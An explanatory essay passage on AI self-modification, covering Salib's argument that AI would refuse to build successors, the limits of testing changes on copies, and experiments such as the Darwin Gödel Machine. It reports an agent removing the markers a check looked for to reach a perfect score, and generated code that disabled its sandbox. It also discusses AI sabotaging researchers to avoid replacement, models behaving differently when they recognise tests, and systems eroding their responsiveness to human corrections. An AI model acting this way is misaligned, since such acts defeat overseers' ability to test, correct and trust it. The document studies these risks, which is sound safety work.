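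The growth also depends on discounting. If the owner cares as little about step 45 as the agent does, the owner loses only 0.1 overall. The problem arises when the owner cares about the distant future but built an impatient agent because planning far ahead takes too much computing. A more patient agent would last longer. With γ at 0.99 and the same initial error of 1 percent, the collapse could come at step 460 instead of step 45.

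Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew its own choices were unreliable would be more reluctant to modify itself. Shah's general reasoner is supposed to have this kind of knowledge. Tětek and colleagues warn that the knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent would make the same sort of errors when reasoning about its own unreliability.

### Why a system might refuse to improve itself

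Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that capable systems will be very reluctant to improve themselves, despite the drive towards self-improvement that Omohundro predicted. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that a more capable AI would threaten people. The successor might have different goals and be better at achieving them. He says that words such as "fear" can be taken as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

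The obvious precaution is for the AI to give its successor the same goal it has. Salib considers an AI whose designers rewarded it in training for making paperclips. It could copy the reward formula into its successor. But if the formula credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the successor will be the stronger competitor.

The AI could instead arrange for both of them to maximise a single shared score. That would work only if the AI wanted what the score measures, which training doesn't guarantee. A system can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the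 last chest, although the extra keys were useless.

In the same way, the paperclip AI might have learned to value bending metal into the right shape. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard the outcome as a failure. To pass on its own goal, the first AI would need to find that goal among billions of weights, which nobody knows how to do.

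In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib argued that an AI that trains itself further may also change its goals. It might start as a paperclip maker and end up breaking into the software that records its reward to set the number as high as possible. Salib was responding to Alan Rozenshtein, who raised the possibility that self-improvement avoids the problem because there is no second agent. Rozenshtein's reasoning was that people who improve themselves usually don't worry about their own motives, as they would about those of an agent they hired.

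Human self-improvement is perhaps a poor guide to the dangers of an AI system modifying itself. A course in statistics rarely changes someone's idea of what matters in life, but it also can't alter every connection in the brain at once, the way a round of training can alter every weight in a network.

### Six orders of arrival

Salib concludes that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities. It has to be able to improve itself, to recognise that doing so is risky, and to make sure that an improved version keeps its goals. He calls the last of these solving alignment, although here it means alignment with the AI's own goals. The possible orders lead to different results:

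| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can improve itself, having solved alignment | Low |
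| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The commenter's prediction matches the orders that begin with improvement. Shah's prediction best fits the third row, except that he expected the AI to try changes on copies instead of waiting.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because abilities usually arrive in order of difficulty. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system could have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also be good at AI research. Solving alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. He adds that most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance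 AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at research.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems have any influence over it. They would be able to see the danger but not yet remove it, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

Salib also argues that if he is wrong about the order, that may be good news. If alignment usually came before self-improvement, it would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should be able to solve alignment soon. If alignment usually came before any recognition of risk, systems would have to become aligned without anyone trying, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent agents come to accept the same moral truths. But people would be safe only if those truths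 were compatible with human values.

### Is the danger easier to see than to create?

Salib has less of an answer to the commenter's worry that an AI would improve itself before it recognised the danger. He expects the AI to pause at about human level, since nearly everyone can understand the risk. But this assumes that the earlier changes leave the AI able to recognise it. If one of them had removed its concern for its original goals, a later version could understand Salib's argument and apply it only to its new goals. It would then carefully protect a change that the original AI would have tried to prevent.

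The ranking also treats recognising the risk as a single ability, although a system can know about a danger in general without seeing it in a particular case. Rozenshtein suggested that future models would learn about the risk from Salib's paper once it was in their training data. A model that had read the paper might well hesitate to train a successor, but it might not see how the paper applies to changing a setting that controls how long it keeps its notes. The commenter's claim was mostly about changes of this second kind, and GPT-4's ability to explain the general argument is not much evidence of whether a model would recognise the risk in them.

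An AI may also need less understanding to improve itself than Salib assumes. Eurisko rewrote its own rules while understanding only fragments of itself, and many current agents keep whichever edits raise their scores. Salib told Rozenshtein that models might help produce better successors just by writing training text for them, which wouldn't require the models to be elite computer scientists.

He does discuss systems that improve AI without any awareness of their own goals, and considers them a serious danger. But he doesn't count them as self-improving in the relevant sense, because people would be using them as tools. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his title suggests. He may be right about agents that set out to become more capable, but much self-modification could happen without such an agent.

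### Improvement without a new agent in charge

Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, where several readers objected that an AI could become much more capable without handing control to a successor. It could learn more about the world, build faster processors, or train many narrow systems to work as its "fingers". One reader compared this to people who take medication or practise reasoning techniques without much fear of becoming somebody else. The reader said that, as a mind running on a computer, they would accept better hardware fairly readily and would consider adding a calculator or a search engine before changing the core of their thinking. These additions might make them clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe.

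Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, and said his argument concerns those that could plausibly change a system's goals in unplanned ways. He thought the safer kinds were less likely to transform what a system can do, and he doubted that they are entirely safe. For example, a mind running thousands of times faster would find the outside world extremely slow and might come to want different things. Building better processors could also require building a factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

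The readers' reply still weakens the prediction that progress will level off. An AI that refuses to retrain itself might gain a great deal from better tools, and each gain would help it find the next. The reply also fits what developers already do, since the scaffold and tools around a language model greatly affect what it can accomplish. But an AI can limit itself to safe changes only if it can tell which changes are safe.

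Another reader suggested that the AI could change itself gradually, check after each step that its values were intact, and restore a backup if they weren't. Salib answered that once the values had changed, the new version wouldn't want to restore the old one. He allowed that the AI might detect the drift just before it happened, but doubted it could do so without being able to interpret its own weights. His answer is weaker if the AI tries the change on a copy first, because the original version then decides whether to adopt it.

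### When waiting is also dangerous

An AI compares improving itself with whatever will happen if it doesn't. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 by its own standards if it stays as it is and nobody interferes. If it improves itself, it has a 70 percent chance of keeping its goals and achieving 120, and a 30 percent chance of losing them and achieving nothing. The expected value of improving is 84, which is less than 100, so it chooses not to.

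Now suppose that people might shut the AI down, or a rival might overtake it, before it achieves anything, and that improving itself would remove this threat. If the AI thinks the chance of this happening is above 16 percent, waiting is worth less than 84, so it takes the gamble. It understands the risk of changing itself just as well as before, but waiting is now riskier.

A safer method of improvement can also lead an AI to go ahead with improving itself. One reader proposed that the AI make copies of itself, forbid them to make their own copies, and delete each one after a short time or a single task, so that their goals would have little time to drift. If this raised the AI's achievement only to 110 but had a 5 percent chance of going wrong, its expected value would be 104.5, and the AI would do it even without competition. The reader thought an AI under pressure would probably accept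 the remaining risk, and might use the copies to look for a more permanent solution to alignment.

Caution among most systems may also not be enough when they compete, because any system that did improve itself would become more capable than the rest. If 100 systems could improve themselves and each independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be about 0.6 percent.

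Salib expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do. There would be few of them at first, and a single system would have nobody to coordinate with. Several systems might show each other their code to prove their intentions, and identical copies could predict one another. But he acknowledges that reading another system's plans from its code may require interpretability methods that nobody has. For modern networks, much the same gap in knowledge makes a successor frightening. If AI systems could reliably read each other's goals, they could probably read a successor's too, and would have less reason to abstain from creating one.

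### Solving the problem for whom?

In Salib's third order, the pause ends when the AI learns to make a successor keep its goals. It can then improve itself as far as it likes, and people are no safer unless its goals were already good for them. In the interview, Rozenshtein suggested that people would presumably have solved alignment by then as well, since they would still control the models. Salib, however, thought a system only slightly smarter than people might solve the problem sooner than they could, though people would have a better chance of noticing and stopping a system at that level.

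Even if people learned the AI's method, they might not be able to use it. The AI needs a way to carry its existing goals, whatever they are, into a new system. Its developers also need to get the right goals into a system to begin with.

If developers have already built an AI that wants what they want, its reluctance to modify itself protects them too, because it will refuse to create a successor that might want something else. This is close to Christiano's view that self-modification is unlikely to undo a success that people have already achieved.

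### Caution that stops all change

Shah objected that a protocol might be so strict that self-modification never happens. An AI that follows Salib's reasoning reaches much the same result without a protocol. It rejects every substantial change, including those that would have turned out well, until it has solved a problem that may take it many years.

Tětek and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that can't trust its own choices might be wise not to modify itself. But the owner loses something, as under an outright ban on self-modification, because the agent can only report its faults. The loss is small when the owner can make the repair, but larger when the fault lies in weights that nobody can read and the only remedy is more training of the kind the agent is trying to avoid.

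An AI might also try to stop people from making such changes. Salib suggests that systems which fear more capable AI could hinder human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or misleading them with false results. These systems would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He presents this as a way that AI might save people from building something worse, but the same behavior would sabotage a developer's attempt to correct a model's goals. One reader thought the resulting situation seemed unstable and asked what would happen afterwards.

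Developers now rely on models for a growing share of AI research, so a model with a motive to refuse to help build its successor would have many chances to do so. This growing reliance is some evidence that models don't generally refuse, even though they can explain why a system might. But it doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction is about systems that pursue their own goals and can choose whether to improve themselves. People still decide what to build, and current models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten. They may also help because developers trained them to.

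## What a trial on a copy can and cannot show

Shah expected a sensible system to try a change on a copy before adopting it. A program can test changes to itself far better than a person can, but some harmful changes will pass even a very long trial.

### What copies make possible

The coding agent can test a change by duplicating its folder, editing one line of the duplicate, and running both versions on the same task with the same random numbers. As long as nothing else varies, any difference in the results comes from the edit. Medical researchers can't run this kind of test, because a patient can't both take a drug and go without it during the same month. They instead give the drug to one group and withhold it from another, which shows the average effect but not the effect on any particular patient.

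The agent can also run hundreds of copies at once. When one goes wrong, the owner can restore it to its state before the mistake and run it again while recording more of what it does. Anyone with access to the network can read every value inside it exactly, which no brain scan can do for a brain, but reading the values is far from understanding the network.

An AI would have a practical reason to work on copies even if it never thought about its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) point out in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that a program may crash if it rewrites the lines it is currently executing. They expect an AI to edit a copy of its code instead, start the copy, and keep a way to stop it and return to the original. The original, which they call the parent, has to test whether the copy, or child, performs better, has bugs, might stop working,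 or has departed from the parent's values.

This supports Shah's prediction that systems will use copies. But an agent that learned the habit from crashes might check only that the copy runs.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a modified copy fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

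*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the owner can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials would all succeed less than one time in 20.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could stay within that bound and still fail ten times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, or about one failure every three years for this agent, the owner would need three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, a single copy would need 57 years. A thousand copies could finish in three weeks, so running trials in parallel makes some otherwise impractical standards practical.

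The trials also have to be independent. If the owner gets 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each, and failure depends mostly on the task, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 and the bound is about 10 percent. Fixing a fault found in the trials produces another new version, so strictly the count starts again. The bound covers only one change, so a system that makes many also needs something like the error budgets described earlier.

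Owners can find some rare failures faster by creating unusual conditions on purpose. Suppose a new version loses its work whenever the disk is full, which happens on one task in 10,000. With ordinary tasks, the owner would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of encountering a full disk. If the owner fills the disk deliberately, one trial is enough. A program can also generate thousands of odd situations, run the old and new versions on each, and report only those where the two behave differently. This can reveal failures in conditions nobody thought of, if the program happens to generate them.

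Turchin and Denkenberger expect testing to take up a growing share of a self-improving system's time. Some failures are so rare that confirming they are rare may take thousands or millions of tests. The number of possible internal states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that doesn't keep up with this testing will accumulate bugs and become unreliable.

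### Situations that the trial leaves out

The 3/*n* bound applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. Suppose the network connection drops during 2 percent of the owner's real tasks, and the new version always loses its work when this happens. If the sandbox has no network, three million trials without a failure will give a bound of one in a million, even though the real failure rate is at least 2 percent.

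The owner could make the sandbox more realistic by connecting it to real services, but the copy could then affect them. Tests that AI developers ran in 2026 affected real systems outside the test environment, so the owner cannot be sure that a sandbox will contain the copy. Giving the copy fewer connections reduces this risk, but the owner then learns less about how it behaves when connected.

A trial can also end before the harm begins. Suppose the agent changes how it files its notes, and the new system starts returning the wrong notes once it holds about 1,000. Three hundred copies that each work for one session will not reach that point, but one copy that works for 1,000 sessions will. The owner could save time by giving a copy 1,000 old notes at the start, but would first have to suspect that the number of notes matters.

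Some effects of a change take time to appear because they depend on the outside world, and more computing power cannot shorten the wait. For example, a new version might write such reassuring reports that its owner gradually stops reading them. A trial would show this only if somebody watched an owner for months. Demski and colleagues raised a more general form of this problem when they observed that the consequences of a permanent change never end. The best protection is probably to keep the old version ready and continue comparing the two after the change. This works for harm that an owner can notice and undo.

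### Faults that both versions share

Comparing two versions shows where they differ, so it can't reveal a fault that both have. If the original agent never thinks to check that it can restore a backup, its copy won't either, and the original won't notice the omission when it reads the copy's results. The coding agent can duplicate its scaffold and memory, but both versions still use the same network on the developer's servers, so they have a great deal in common.

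A system that trains a new network might try to avoid passing on its faults by choosing the training examples carefully. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that cats are its favourite.

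Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let both start from *w*, and let the teacher's trait move its weights to *w* + *d*, where *d* is small. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by about

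η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*

The overlap between this step and *d* is η|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the student may also pick up some of the teacher's love of cats. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original theory covers only one step, whereas real training takes many.

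Experiments have given different results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile result of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In one of their tests, at the most favourable LoRA setting for that test, training raised the share of a model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent. When they used different standing instructions from those in training, the figure fell to about 20 percent or less. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network.

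Others have since found it under ordinary training as well. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, built the bias directly into the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction, and this version did transfer when they trained the student's whole network. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer with full training in a small model, using number lists from a teacher they had trained to favour an animal. They then varied how closely the teacher and student were related:

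| Relation between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any untreated student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is far stronger between copies of one model, though it can occur between models with different origins. A system that trains a copy of itself on text it wrote is in the first row. The coding agent, for example, might have the goal of getting its tests reported as passed and write thousands of ordinary programming examples to train its successor. Even if the owner removed every example that mentions tests, the successor might still acquire that goal. The old and new versions would then behave alike,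 so the trial would find nothing wrong.

This is still a conjecture for goals in large models. Tang and colleagues used models much smaller than current commercial ones and measured simple preferences. Morgulis and Hewitt report that other researchers have transferred misaligned behaviour this way, but the effects were modest, and the students behaved worse in general without acquiring any particular aim. The training method probably matters too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes training a student to match all of the teacher's next-word probabilities as a richer channel for such transfer than training it on the words the teacher chose.

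Inspection may help even when the examples look harmless. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model and trained a single adjustment to its internal activity on the number lists. The adjustment closely matched the bias they had planted, and they could get the model to describe the bias in words by applying it. They had planted the bias in a form that suits this method, so the method may work less well on a bias that arose by accident.

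The same effect could make it easier for an AI to pass its goals to a successor, which Salib thought was very hard. If traits pass through ordinary text, an AI might preserve some of its goals without finding where they are stored in its weights. But the transfer is still so uneven that the AI could hardly rely on it.

### Copies that recognise a trial

A trial also misleads if the copy recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen during an experimental training run and could affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding reasoning about being tested to a model's written thoughts, or removing it, changed how often the model took covert actions.

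Later studies suggest that such a rise is common when developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses two openly available models that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training. The one with more training mentioned being tested about twice as often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a similar rise in metagaming across successive versions of OpenAI's o3. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about oversight and feedback outside the scenario in front of the model. It was rare for those versions to recognise a test of their preferences and then openly choose against what the grader wanted. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often in one arrangement of the instructions.

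Models can also tell tests from real use when researchers ask them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from ordinary use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The models partly recognised style, since the model that had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

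A model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to what it has recognised. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. The unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

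In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks: if a model mentions the test in 20 percent of runs, how far can testers trust the other 80 percent? *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the test so often.

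Reading the network's internals has not solved this. Heidari and colleagues found a signal in each of six open models that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. But the signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and the models rarely mentioned one.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to check such methods against a known answer. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried three ways of reading the model's internals that used no information about the symbol, and none could reliably predict when it would appear. This was an easier problem than an owner would face, because the model mostly responded to conspicuous cues. Even when its instructions didn't say whether it was in a test, it added the symbol to its replies to 99.7 percent of questions from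 a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 5 percent of a set of harmful requests written for safety testing.

A copy's recognition that it is in a trial makes the result misleading only if it changes what the copy does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that spoken awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests depending on whether they thought they were observed, and another study which found that spoken awareness had limited effect on behaviour. Many current models may therefore behave much the same in a trial as outside it. But an owner needs to know whether the particular copy under test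 does, and a change to that copy may have affected this.

A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose the copy recognises a share *r* of trials and always behaves well in those, and that the rest resemble real use. After *n* clean trials, the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

With 300 trials, this is 1 percent if the copy recognises none of them, and 10 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 99 in 100, the formula gives 100 percent, so the trials rule out nothing. Nobody can currently measure *r* well enough to know which of these figures applies.

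The owner can at least make trials harder to recognise. The coding agent's old tasks came from real work, so they should look less like a test than exam questions do. The owner could also give each new task to both the original and the copy, and use only the original's answer. The copy would then see what it would see in real use, until it took an action whose effects the sandbox had to fake.

### Changes to the part that judges changes

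A new test step is also hard to evaluate in a trial, because the coding agent uses it only when editing a program, and the damage from a bad one may appear only after several edits. If the agent compares the two versions on a few ordinary tasks, they may look identical. To see the difference, it has to let the copy make a series of changes to itself in the sandbox and then examine the result. At 20 changes per trial, 300 trials involve 6,000 changes.

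The agent could also plant known faults and count how many each test step catches. If the old step catches 180 out of 200 and the new one catches 190, the new one is probably better at finding faults of those kinds. If the two disagree on a real edit, where nobody knows the answer, the old step can't settle the disagreement, because it was replaced for making mistakes.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that tests of present behaviour miss this class of changes. They want a self-modifying system to remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it after it has changed. In their simplest example, a system learns both from rewards for its tasks and from human corrections. It repeatedly edits its own learning rule so that the corrections count for less, and each correction has less effect than the one before. The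 system still passes every performance test because it does its tasks well and keeps improving at them.

Suppose each edit reduces the weight the system gives to corrections by 10 percent. After 20 edits, a correction has about 12 percent of its original effect (0.9<sup>20</sup>), although no single edit looked drastic. The system may never have decided to resist its owner. Wang and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a small artificial experiment, where visible competence hardly changed while corrections lost their effect. They don't claim to have observed it in systems in use.

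One proposal is to test how strongly a modified system responds to a batch of corrections. A trial on copies suits this test well because the owner can correct a mistake in both the original and modified versions, see whether each avoids similar mistakes afterwards, and then delete the corrected copies. The same test would leave a person changed. The trial can also detect a loss of the ability to learn from corrections that would otherwise appear much later, provided the copy doesn't recognise the test and pretend to learn.

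### Changes to goals

An early comment on LessWrong argued that experiments suit every change except one to the utility function. The commenter expected an AI to alter one variable at a time and set each change to expire. But a system whose utility function had changed would object to changing back as strongly as it had once objected to the change, so it would have a strong reason to cancel the expiry. The commenter called the loss from such a change infinite, which is an exaggeration, since a slight change in goals might cause only a tiny loss.

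The comment is right about a system that experiments on itself directly. But if the system experiments on a copy, the original keeps its goals and judges the result. The modified copy may approve of itself completely, but its approval doesn't affect the decision. Turchin and Denkenberger's parent system does this when it checks the child against the parent's own values.

This reply is probably good enough for most accidental changes. For example, a copy of the coding agent with the shortened notes would have no reason to hide what it left out of its reports.

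The reply is weaker if the changed copy knows it is being tested. If the copy wants something new and knows that the original will delete it for that, it has a reason to act as the original would until the trial ends. It would hardly need the skill that Li and colleagues measured, because it has the original's memories and may remember planning the trial. The original could remove those memories from the copy, but if the original always tests its changes, the copy could still guess that any session might be a trial.

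A copy's uncertainty about whether it is still in a simulation can also help the original. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the original could run the copy inside several layers of simulation, so that the copy never knows whether it has reached the real world. A copy that might still be under observation has a reason to keep behaving well, but only while it thinks somebody could still shut it down.

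The parent must therefore be able to turn the child off before the child can resist. If the child passes, the parent must be willing to turn itself off. Turchin and Denkenberger list refusal by either side among the ways the handover could fail. A parent that stays in charge indefinitely avoids one of these failures but never adopts the improvement.

If the original judges the copy, it will also reject its owner's corrections to its goals, much as Armstrong's naive agent in Cake or Death avoids being corrected. The owner therefore has to judge changes like this. The owner's wishes stay the same throughout the trial, so they can serve as a standard that neither version controls. But the owner sees only what the two versions do, not what the original knows about its own plans, so a copy that hides its goals may deceive the owner more easily than it could deceive the original.

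## What self-modifying systems have done in experiments

Researchers have built systems that rewrite their own code, memory or weights, and some have damaged themselves or cheated on their tests. Only precautions that a system took by itself are evidence that caution appears unprompted, and in most of these experiments people supplied nearly all the precautions.

### Two early experiments

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of small games for testing learning agents. In the game about self-modification, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for each step. On the way it can drink a glass of whisky worth 5 points, but this makes most of the agent's later moves random. The designers fixed everything else about the agent and provided no sandbox or acceptance test. The change takes effect as soon as the agent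 drinks.

Whether an agent avoids the whisky depends on how it learns. Some methods estimate how well the agent's actual behaviour will turn out, including its random moves. An agent that learns this way finds that drinking leads to long walks that lower its score, so it goes around the whisky. Other methods assume that the agent will choose perfectly from the next step on. An agent that learns this way counts the whisky's 5 points but not the effect of its later random moves, so it drinks. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent makes a similar mistake, because it doesn't foresee that a change to itself will change its later choices. Even the agent that avoids the whisky learns to do so by drinking it in many earlier rounds, which works only because the game restarts.

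Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023. They started with a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, then had it improve itself. The program could change how it searched for improvements, but not the language model or the scoring. Over several rounds, it got better with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Zelikman and colleagues also supplied a sandbox, which the program could turn off by changing a setting. GPT-4 wrote code that did this in well under 1 percent of attempts. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, a system that wrote 1,000 programs would have a 63 percent chance of turning off the sandbox at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>).

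### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests on programming problems. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system can rewrite the scaffold, including its prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language model, the test problems or the procedure for choosing which agents to modify next. Everything runs in a sandbox with time limits.

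The system keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. To make a new one, it picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of test problems the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours those with few working children. An agent that solves half the problems and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth but has no working children has nearly the same weight, 0.047.

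OpenAI's o1 model then reads a record of the parent's attempt at a problem and proposes one general improvement. The parent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into its own program to create a child. The child first attempts 10 problems, mainly as a check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software faults that Sengupta also used, the most promising children then attempted another 140.

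A child enters the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This test is much looser than the statistical ones described earlier, but accepting a worse child does little harm because the parent stays in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best of many agents usually looks somewhat better than it is, for the reason ZayxShawn gives, but luck can't account for most of this gain. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved twice as many Polyglot problems as the original, although it had never practised on them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

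### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of problems, of which the original agent solved 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench score | Polyglot score | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |
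| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Even in the full system, only 51.3 percent of the new agents could edit code. If an agent had modified its only copy, and each change had independently had the same chance of leaving it able to edit code, it would have had less than a 4 percent chance of keeping that ability through five changes.

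Without the archive, the system hardly improved. It still threw away agents that couldn't edit code, but it couldn't return to an older agent when a change made the new one worse but left it able to edit code. Shah expected a system to notice and undo such changes. In this experiment, people wrote the procedure for returning to older versions, and the agents couldn't alter it.

The archive also let the system keep changes that seemed bad at first. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents. A protocol that rejected every drop in score would have blocked this line of descent.

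The agents did take some precautions themselves. One parent agent had an editing tool that overwrote whole files, which it replaced with a tool that changes a single passage and makes no edit if the passage is missing or appears more than once. The agent also wrote five tests for the new tool, including one for each of these two cases. Many later improvements built on this change.

This is the kind of care Shah expected, but it was partly prompted. The instructions for a coding task include how to test the program. The instructions for proposing improvements include a warning about endless loops, which could make an agent hang, and advice to check how existing functions work before using them. Programmers write tests for all sorts of software, so the agent may have done the same without considering that this program was itself.

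### A perfect score without the improvement

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a specific fault. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of using a tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect made-up tool use, the researchers added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. A model that imitated these records would tend to copy the markers into its invented ones, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the tool use was made up. The score ranged from 0 to 2, averaged over three programming problems. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding made-up tool use, and could earn more only if it made up none and actually used tools.

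One agent scored 1.67 by reducing how often the model invented results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by changing how the program recorded tool use and removing the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction not to alter them. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

This is a counterexample to Shah's expectation that a bad change will usually show up as worse performance. Eurisko's cheating rule had also earned an almost perfect rating, and again it was people who noticed the problem. The change would have passed a trial on a copy if the trial used the same score, and a backup would have helped only if somebody saw a reason to restore it.

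The change doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The new code stores the same information in a tidier format, and a programmer might have written it for that reason alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. When they left it visible, this kind of cheating was more common, apparently because the agents could see how the test worked. A careful agent could have used the same knowledge to protect the test.

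### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that step too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and the other modifies the whole program, including itself.

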